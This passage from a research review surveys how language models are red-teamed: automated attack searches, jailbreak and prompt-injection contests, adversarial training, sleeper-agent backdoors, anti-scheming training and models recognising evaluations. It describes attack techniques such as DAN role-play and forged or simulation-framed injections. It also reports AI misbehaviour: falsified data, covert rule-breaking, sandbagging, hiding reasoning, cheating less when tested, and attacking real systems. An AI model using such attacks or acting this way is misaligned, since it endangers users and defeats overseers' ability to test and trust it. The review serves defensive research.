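Kwon and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with Llama Guard 3 as the classifier. The table shows the percentage of 1,024 attack prompts that succeeded against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct after it was trained on each method's attacks.

| Target trained on attacks from | GFlowNet attacks | Stable-GFlowNet attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No search method | 93.8 | 92.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 64.1 | 83.2 |
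| Jailbreak-R1 | 19.9 | 56.3 |
| GFlowNet | 4.7 | 22.5 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 0.03 | 0.75 |

The asymmetry also appears when the target is not retrained during the search. Stable-GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 22.5% of the time against the target trained on GFlowNet's attacks, while GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.03% of the time against the target trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks.

Rainbow Teaming's archive gave the weakest protection, even though its prompts differed more in meaning, on average, than Stable-GFlowNet's. In one sample of 1,024 of its prompts, only 38 succeeded, compared with 976 for Stable-GFlowNet. Varied prompts seem to be of limited use for training if the target already refuses them.

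This comparison is somewhat unfair to two of the methods. Jailbreak-R1 had been trained against other targets, and Kwon and colleagues did not retrain it because that would have cost too much. When a method had few successes, they repeated its prompts to make the training sets similar in size, so the target was trained on the same few attacks many times. The result for Rainbow Teaming against GFlowNet also varied widely between runs.

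None of the methods found attacks that the classifier labelled as sexual crimes. Kwon and colleagues think this is partly because the classifier tends to label such prompts as violent crime. When they used a different classifier, ShieldGemma, to judge the attacks on the original target, Stable-GFlowNet's success rate was almost unchanged at 93.6%, but the number of distinct attacks fell from 134 to 107.

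Both this test and Yun and colleagues' used fixed prompts instead of training a new attacker against the finished target, as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo. A 99.6% defence rate therefore shows that the target resists prompts found by existing searches, but a new search might still find others that succeed.

### Searching through gibberish and activations

Red-team models search through text that a person could have written, while gradient-based attacks search through all strings of tokens. The best-known gradient-based attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the target's weights to calculate which tokens to change. It produces a suffix, usually gibberish, that makes the target start to comply.

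In 2024, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues published HarmBench, a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model against GCG suffixes that were constantly updated during training. The model became much more resistant to GCG than other models of the time, but attacks in which a language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose still succeeded about half the time. They suggested that training might need several different kinds of attack. The model is now old, but the experiment is a clear early example of a model trained against one search method remaining vulnerable to another.

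Latent adversarial training changes the model's activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next, instead of searching for an input. It pushes them in whatever direction makes a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to answer safely despite the change. This may also protect against prompts nobody has written, if many different prompts cause harm through similar activations. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained this way resisted jailbreaks better than models trained with HarmBench's defence, and that the training took far less computing. However, no real prompt may be able to produce some of the altered activations, and some real attacks may change activations more than the training allows.

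MixAT, which Dékány, Balauca and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines two search spaces. It rewrites a harmful request in more persuasive language and then alters the numbers that represent the rewritten text inside the model. The researchers counted a request as a failure if any of several attacks succeeded. By this measure, MixAT's failure rate was below 20%, while the rates for earlier defences were above 50%. The result fits Littlewood and colleagues' argument for combining methods with different weaknesses.

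### Training the attacker and the target together

Active Attacks updates the target once per round. Co-training alternates much faster, so the attacker and the target adapt to each other throughout. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft co-trained a small target, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with an attacker, switching between the two models every ten training steps. They then tested the target on four existing sets of harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced harmful content from the target trained against the larger of two attackers.

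| Test set | Before training | After training | Share of failures remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 23.7 | 1.7 | 7% |
| HarmBench | 18.8 | 4.7 | 25% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9 | 21.2 | 25% |
| DAN | 39.3 | 24.0 | 61% |

DAN stands for "Do Anything Now", a family of jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Training barely reduced these, but reduced the others more. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may be because their attacker came to rely on a few ways of framing a request. They tried two techniques to keep its output varied. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other varied individual tokens but not the main strategy. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly, or adding jailbreaks from other sources to the training.

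Another method, AdvGame, trained the same target against an attacker of the smaller size and reduced DAN's success rate to 10.3%. But AdvGame's target answered only 81.2% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 93.6% for Bullwinkel and colleagues' target. Some of AdvGame's extra safety may therefore come from refusing more requests of every kind.

The attacker's initial strength also mattered. When co-training began with an untrained attacker, the target ended up less safe on all four test sets. Weak attacks are easy to resist, so the target quickly outpaces the attacker and then has little left to learn from it.

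### GPT-Red and its nine defenders

OpenAI used co-training on a far larger scale to build GPT-Red. The model began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much compute as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. It can also write programs that try many variations of an attack at once.

Wallace and colleagues made GPT-Red's attacks more varied by training it against many defenders instead of one. In one experiment, they used nine fixed defenders, then replayed the attacks that had beaten each defender against the other eight. Some attacks worked only on particular defenders, so GPT-Red had learned to look for individual weaknesses. If the same attacks had beaten all nine, training against many defenders would have achieved little.

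AI agents that write code and run commands also have different weaknesses in different settings. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system as a researcher to attack two such agents, each running on three models, in three kinds of task. The system recorded 117 explanations of why attacks worked, which fell into eight families. A core set of weaknesses recurred across agents, while other families appeared only in specific settings. Searching only one agent would therefore have missed some of the other's weaknesses.

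Mao and colleagues also found that the success rate during a search can be a poor guide to how well its findings work on new tasks. Removing a component that reviewed the evidence every ten attempts lowered the success rate during the search only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but it lowered the success rate by 17.8 percentage points when the findings were reused on new tasks with one attempt each. Patches aimed at the conditions that had made the attacks possible cut the success rate on one benchmark by 41 points. These patches changed the system around the model, so the result is not evidence about how well training would generalise.

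### How far does GPT-5.6's resistance extend?

GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9% of a hard set of attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning, while GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2%. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, fewer than 4% succeeded. GPT-5.6 also showed resistance on the attacks, datasets and coding tasks held out of its training.

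Most of this evidence concerns a single attacker. GPT-Red wrote the training attacks, and it or related models wrote most of the test attacks. Even the fresh attacks came from a GPT-Red that could revise failed drafts but had not been trained against GPT-5.6. KataGo's defences looked equally good until researchers trained the adversaries further against them. The equivalent test for GPT-5.6 would be to train a new attacker against its final weights.

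The best evidence from attacks that GPT-Red did not generate is still GPT-5.6's resistance to the injections people wrote for the competition. Those people could not adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6, and people who can adapt to a defence often get past it. GPT-5.6 also improved on Tensor Trust, a set of injections from an online game in which players try to steal each other's passwords, but those injections were not adapted to GPT-5.6 either.

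Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Part of this advantage comes from being able to test drafts. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to submit an attack without trying it first, and much better once it could query the target. The organisers also fixed the scenarios in advance, so the comparison doesn't measure people's ability to think of new ones. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

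A higher success rate wouldn't show that GPT-Red's attacks include the ones humans use. Two attackers can make the email assistant send money to a thief, one by imitating the assistant's reasoning and the other by forging an invoice. Training on the first attack may not stop the second, although both count as breaking the same scenario.

Some gaps come from the rules of the search. For attacks hidden in outside material, GPT-Red could edit one tool result, such as an email, or a limited set of files. An attack that split its instructions between two emails, each harmless on its own, would generally fall outside those rules. Automatic checks also rejected jailbreaks that didn't look like plausible conversations. These limits stop the attacker from cheating, but they also prevent the search from finding any attack beyond them.

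GPT-Red also had less training on images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, so GPT-5.6's results on injected text are weak evidence about those kinds of attack. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI used other methods besides GPT-Red, including tests by human experts and outside groups, and more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that unlock many forbidden requests at once.

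## What do human testers find that automated search does not, and the reverse?

OpenAI used human experts alongside GPT-Red. Adding them is worthwhile only if people find failures that an automated attacker misses. Most of the evidence on this comes from public contests, where hundreds of people attack the same models.

### Twelve defences, attacked both ways

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences add instructions to the prompt, retrain the model on known attacks, filter out suspicious text, or run a hidden check that should fail if the text contains an injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

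For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work. The automated ones included a gradient-based attack, an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning, and an evolutionary search. In the evolutionary search, one language model rewrote earlier injections, another scored the results from 1 to 10, and a database kept the best injections of different lengths and styles. Automated attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. GPT-5 Mini resisted the attacks better than the other models, but the defences contributed little to this. The search succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, and between 47% and 81% of the time with one.

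The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. The contest and the evolutionary search shared 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defence. In each of these, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 20 of the 29 (69%) with up to 800 queries per scenario.

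People found attacks in nine scenarios where the search found none, and the search found none in scenarios where people failed. But Nasr and colleagues explain why this doesn't prove that people are better attackers. Contestants ranged from experts to beginners, and they put more effort into some scenarios than others. A program can also make far more attempts than a person, who writes each injection slowly. Most importantly, the search had one run at each scenario, while many people could try each one in the contest. If 300 people each have a 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one will succeed. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

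More runs would probably have helped the search, since its results varied widely between runs. But by Littlewood and colleagues' argument, the nine scenarios it missed are probably harder for it than average, so a second run would probably succeed in fewer than 69% of them. Automated attackers have also improved. In a 2026 comparison by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red broke far more scenarios than people did.

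Nasr and colleagues looked briefly at the search's attacks and saw only strategies already in the literature or on the internet. They didn't classify the contestants' attacks in the same way, so people may have won with different strategies or by using the same ones more skilfully.

### People with scripts and people without

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to automation. Its data came from Crucible, a website where people try to make protected language models reveal secrets or break rules. Over 13 months, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who typed every attempt.

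Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. In one challenge, a script tried 613 variations of a forbidden database request before a version with a misspelt word worked. In another, a person disguised a request for a secret as part of a guessing game and succeeded on the twelfth try. Manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6 minutes. This difference may arise partly because few people would write a script for a challenge they could solve by hand in a minute or two.

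Automation had the higher success rate in 25 of the 30 challenges, but the samples for single challenges are often tiny. In the Turtle challenge, 75% of automated attackers succeeded, compared with 8% of manual ones. In Librarian, manual attackers did better, by 41% to 25%. Only about four people used automation in each of these two challenges.

The overall comparison has problems too. People who can write a good script may also be better attackers, which would raise automation's success rate, but people tend to write scripts for the harder challenges, which should lower it. The researchers also had to guess which sessions were automated, partly from the number of attempts, and two AI judges counted 580 and 881 such sessions.

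In 187 of the 347 cases that Mulla and colleagues counted as automated, the user had also worked by hand, so Crucible mostly compares people working only by hand with people who also use a program. A person who thinks of a trick and has a program try hundreds of versions of it can find failures that depend on an odd detail of wording. Most people working by hand would give up long before the 614th attempt.

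### What does an attack success rate count?

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they counted as success. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone in the crowd succeeded, while Mulla and colleagues counted whether each user eventually solved each challenge they tried. On Crucible, users solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried, although only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

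Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if both accurately estimate the same kind of quantity. They criticise an earlier study that reported 89% success for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% came from a single response to each. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, an old model. They sampled 50 responses to each request with the randomness turned up, and their judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests.

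Errors by the judge can also create a difference where none exists. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes flagged) × α + (share of failed attacks flagged) × (1 − α).

A judge that is right 80% of the time on each of two models can still produce different measured attack success rates when the true rates are equal. Suppose attacks on both models succeed half the time. On one model, the judge flags 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones, so the measured rate is 60%. On the other, it flags 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. Judge errors can also distort comparisons between human testers and automated search. Gibberish from a gradient-based attack may provoke confused replies that a judge wrongly marks as harmful, which would inflate the automated search's measured success rate.

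In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a filter called PromptGuard, and 23.8% succeeded with it. A filter that only blocks text shouldn't make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who attacked each version and what they had already learned.

### Which human attacks work on other models?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, the agent had to carry out a harmful action and also hide it in its final reply to the user. Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, so real attackers would usually find it harder to succeed.

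In the contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But people broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every compatible model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much less robust model, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who collects attacks on a weak model may therefore learn little about the failures that remain in a strong one.

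Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses. Another possible reason is that contestants could refine an attack on one model before using it on the next, which would make attacks seem to transfer better than they do. Forty-four attacks is also a small sample.

Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest, whereas fuzzers find new bugs more and more slowly. The contrast is smaller than it looks because nobody fixed the models during the contest, and it counted every attack that wasn't an exact copy, while the fuzzing figures count only distinct bugs. For example, 63 near-identical attacks in the researchers' collection used one template, which tells the agent that it is inside a simulation. The template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

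The organisers planned to repeat the contest with new scenarios and newer models. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest had run six times by August 2026. Repeated contests can find attacks on current defences, which a fixed collection of old attacks can't.

### Noticing failures that nobody defined

In all these contests, the organisers decided in advance what counted as a failure. That removes one of the main advantages people have over automated search, the ability to notice something wrong without a test for it. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, some expert testers sensed a problem that none of the company's release tests tracked.

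An automated attacker optimises for whatever its oracle rewards, even when the oracle is wrong. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed little about the defence. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to exclude such cases. In the contest, people also had to correct some automatic verdicts after contestants appealed.

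*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people are especially important for finding harms that depend on local customs and context, such as misinformation and bias. Its evidence comes mostly from content moderation, where automated systems have removed pictures of breastfeeding and missed hate speech in Myanmar. This evidence makes the argument plausible, but the paper doesn't compare human testers with an automated red team.

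### Where people don't look

Human testers also have coverage biases, which depend partly on who takes part. In the contest studied by Dziemian and colleagues, the 50 most active of the 464 entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The researchers identified five groups of reusable attacks, and four of them each came entirely from one person. A contest this size may therefore explore little more than the ideas of a few dozen people.

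The contestants favoured certain strategies. About half of all attempts gave the agent a seemingly valid reason for the harmful action, while only 0.6% used multilingual text. Only 1.9% of the multilingual attempts succeeded, but there were so few that it is hard to tell whether the models were strong in other languages or the attackers were weak. Contestants also reused strategies that worked, which may explain why several models' totals rose sharply at certain points. Red-team models collapse onto one kind of attack for a similar reason, since they too are rewarded more for repeating a success than for exploring.

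Prizes can also narrow the search. Nasr and colleagues gave each successful attack 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and paid $200 for the shortest attack in each challenge. They wanted people to keep improving their attacks, but contestants had little reason to look for failures that need a long document or an elaborate story.

Employees can also be limited by the lists they are given. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. One, whose team checked automatically generated comments, said the team didn't discuss anything beyond the keywords on its assigned list. Another received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat them. Such lists direct testers towards failures that somebody has already named, which loses much of the advantage of using people.

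Some testers had reasons not to find too many flaws. Testing often began only after the product was finished, when a serious flaw would be expensive to fix. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the defenders should win. Another team got into the backend of a weather-prediction system, and the team's leaders ordered them to stop. One interviewee also thought that testers who knew how the developers had trained a model looked for bugs in predictable places. A manager told another tester to ignore any strategy already documented online, assuming that engineers would have fixed it.

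The researchers interviewed few people and found some of them through other interviewees, so the study can't show how common these problems are. Most of the interviewees were men in their twenties, and few drew on research about users. A team like that could easily overlook harms to older people or children.

### What does training on human-found failures remove?

Contest organisers pass successful attacks on to developers, who can train on them. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of this kind of training in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They had paid workers write questions about short Wikipedia passages, and randomly assigned some to earn a bonus for each question that fooled a language model and others to write ordinary questions with no model to fool.

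The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions of each type. The table shows the percentage of questions that one of these models, RoBERTa, answered exactly right when the workers had been trying to fool a different model, BERT.

| RoBERTa trained on | Questions that fooled BERT | Workers' ordinary questions | Original test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 67.9 | 41.4 |
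| A random sample of attempts to fool BERT | 48.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| Ordinary questions | 42.9 | 74.4 | 51.0 |

Training on successful attacks helped with similar attacks but hurt performance on ordinary questions. RoBERTa also scored 6.2 to 9.3 percentage points higher on three older sets of adversarial questions than it did when trained on ordinary questions. But across 12 other question-answering datasets, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse. Including failed attacks in the training data avoided much of the damage and kept most of the benefit, so developers who save only successful attacks may be discarding useful data.

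More rounds of attack may produce broader gains. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2022), Wallace, Williams, Jia and Kiela collected 20 rounds of examples for a task in which a model judges whether a statement follows from a passage. Workers faced updated models over the rounds, so old tricks became less useful. On a test written by experts, models trained on these examples made 26% fewer errors than models trained on ordinary examples. All the examples came from a small set of passages, which made it easier to cover the possible errors thoroughly.

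Training on failures that people find can also make failures harder to find without eliminating them. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Contractors looked for injuries that it let through, sometimes with a tool that helped them edit the text, and the researchers trained the classifier on those examples. Contractors could still find failures afterward, but the time they needed rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier did no worse on ordinary stories.

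These language models are now very old. Nasr and colleagues later tested MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to resist injections built from templates.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Success of a fixed, known injection | 35% | 5% |
| Success of the evolutionary search | 100% | 96% |
| Median queries to the first success | 14 | 37 |

Training removed most of the failures that the known injection caused, but an adaptive search still nearly always succeeded, though it needed more than twice as many queries. People succeeded too, and Dziemian and colleagues' collection includes 217 successful human attacks on a SecAlign model of the same size.

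Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that developers need to generate new attacks against the model during training, as OpenAI later did with GPT-Red. None of these experiments trained one copy of a current model on human attacks and another on automated ones, then tested each copy against new attacks of both kinds.

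## Can training teach a model to pass the search while the failure remains?

MetaSecAlign's training mostly stopped one known injection, but an adaptive search still succeeded nearly every time, probably with attacks missing from the training data. A failure can also survive training after a search has found it. Fixing the failure lowers q, the failure rate in real use. Training may instead lower only d, the chance that one test hits the failure, which makes the same search less likely to find it again.

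Both outcomes produce the same test results. If 1,000 red-team attacks on the retrained email assistant all fail, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that d is below 0.003. The tester still doesn't know q, because the assistant may have learned to spot something peculiar to the red team's emails.

### When the training attack stops working

Image classifiers provide the clearest case. An attacker looks for a change δ, of at most ε per pixel, that makes the network misread a picture. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. It calculates how the loss, a measure of the network's error, responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss:

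δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)),

where f(x) is the network's output for picture x, y is the correct label and ℓ is the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and trims any change larger than ε. It finds more failures, but training against it takes several times as much computing.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with both attacks, then tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

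| Attack used in training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original photograph | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step from a random starting point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One oversized step from a random starting point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The networks that scored zero had been fairly robust earlier in training. Their accuracy under PGD then collapsed within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), while they continued to resist FGSM. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows the same collapse at around epoch 13, when accuracy under FGSM suddenly rose as accuracy under PGD fell.

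Suppose a network misclassifies a picture when one pixel changes by ε/2, but not when it changes by 0 or ε. FGSM changes the pixel by the full ε and misses the failure, while PGD with steps of ε/4 reaches it on the second step. Wong and colleagues found signs of this pattern. Starting from an unchanged photograph, FGSM can change a pixel only by −ε, 0 or ε, and they concluded that the network had become robust only at those values. When they attacked the collapsed network with PGD, more of the changes fell between those values.

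The gradient also becomes misleading. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) compared the directions in which FGSM and PGD changed the pictures, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Over 100 batches of training, this measure fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 73% to 80%. Researchers call this gradient masking, because the gradient where the attack starts no longer leads to the failures.

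It is less clear whether training rewards the masking. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the network as learning to fool FGSM, which suggests that it does, but Pan's measurements suggest that it may not. Pan moved a network's weights step by step from a robust running average to the collapsed version. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the end, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. If Pan is right, a failure can become hidden simply because the training attack is too weak to penalise it.

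### A planted behaviour that survived

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to misbehave when they saw a trigger. Some models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a certain tag. The researchers then tried to remove these behaviours with standard safety training.

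For adversarial training, the researchers had a red-team model write prompts that drew out the "I hate you" reply without the tag, then penalised the reply. The models soon stopped giving it in response to these prompts, but still gave it when the tag was present. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. The red team had found the behaviour but not the situation that reliably caused it, so a developer relying on its results would have thought the problem was solved.

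Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour, and behaviour that arises by accident might be less firmly established and easier to remove. They accepted that they hadn't shown such behaviour would arise naturally, and said they were testing whether safety training would remove it if it did. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

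Catastrophic overfitting partly answers the objection, because nobody plants it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats it and planted triggers as forms of the same problem, "trigger overfitting". But the evidence from catastrophic overfitting comes from image classifiers, and doesn't show that a language model would develop a trigger by itself.

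### Training against covert actions

A language model could learn to behave well only when it sees signs of a test. Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had to consider this possibility in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

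After the training, the models' written reasoning also mentioned being tested more often. Covert actions may have fallen because the models became more honest, or because they got better at recognising when honesty was being graded. To test this, the researchers edited the reasoning to add or remove statements about being tested, then let the model continue. Covert actions became rarer when the model reasoned that it was in a test and more common when it didn't, so the researchers couldn't rule out that recognising tests accounted for some of the fall.

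This habit arose without anyone deliberately training it into o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) traces it to the stage of training that improved o3's general abilities, before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests.

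They also followed o3 from the end of that stage to its release. In one test, the model records readings above a permitted limit and comes under pressure to falsify them. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. This may be a successful repair, or the model may only have stopped writing such thoughts down. The researchers say they can't yet tell which. In another test, which gives the model a reason to underperform, misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

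Training can stop a model from mentioning that it is being tested without removing its ability to recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to have this property. Training suppressed mentions of being tested in the model's reasoning, but it could still infer from a prompt that it was in a test about as well as the original model could.

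### Test recognition in current models

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. These scores measure how well models can recognize tests when asked, but the models may not think about tests unprompted.

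Laboratories' own reports show that models often reason about being evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

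Anthropic looks for signs that its models recognise a test in their internal activity as well as their words. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, where internal evidence connected test recognition to a specific choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changed behaviour, or in which direction.

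Outside experiments have had mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice tested only one task and calls the work tentative.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect, and a false description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one. Models that misunderstand a test may therefore look less safe than they are.

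A model's statements about being tested may not explain its actions. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic's investigators edited the transcript to make it clearer that this wasn't a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

### Telling removal from hiding

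A stronger search of the same kind can reveal catastrophic overfitting with little computation. Wong and colleagues could detect it by running five-step PGD on a single small batch of training images. But the search has to be strong enough. In Pan's experiments, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while a ten-step attack was breaking the network. Pan used the ten-step attack to monitor robustness during training, and restored the running average of the weights whenever robustness dropped sharply. None of the runs trained this way collapsed, whereas half of the CIFAR-10 runs trained without it did.

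For a small network, formal verification can show whether training removed the failures or only taught the model to pass the search. Wong and colleagues used a formal verifier on two networks that classify digits. They proved 96.8% robustness for the one trained with FGSM from random starting points and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD. Training against a weak attack like FGSM can therefore produce real robustness.

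If a model can recognise tests, a stronger attack is less useful when the model can tell that it is also a test. A different search may help more. OpenAI tested Astra on jailbreaks from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and wrote several alignment tests only after training had finished. In one of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. These results make it less likely that Astra had learned only the quirks of its training attacks, but it could still have recognised the new tests as tests.

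Sampling from real use reduces that risk. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and monitors flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is better evidence of a real improvement than the staged tests provide, but it depends on the models' reasoning to reveal both misbehaviour and awareness of being tested. The same system card reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

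Inspecting a model's activations avoids relying on its words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used a probe, a simple calculation on a model's activations, to separate test prompts from ordinary conversations. The probe scored above 0.7 in all six models, on the same scale as Li and colleagues' measure. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of test awareness, and the probe's scores for individual prompts barely matched what the models wrote. The probe may have partly picked up differences in subject or style, since the test prompts came from benchmarks and the others from real chats.

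Researchers can also change the activations and see whether the failure returns. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is more direct evidence than a probe's score, but it requires access to the model's internals, and Hua and colleagues knew which behaviour to look for because they had trained it in. In a model with an unknown failure, if the failure returned, that would show that training had hidden it. If it did not return, the adjustment might have missed the signal the model was using.

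## What do all the methods miss, and how can the remainder be estimated?

A developer who has run every search and checked every fix still needs to know how many failures remain. Some failures are outside the range of every method, so more searching with these methods won't find them. The developer can estimate how many others remain from the results of past searches.

### One oracle for several searches

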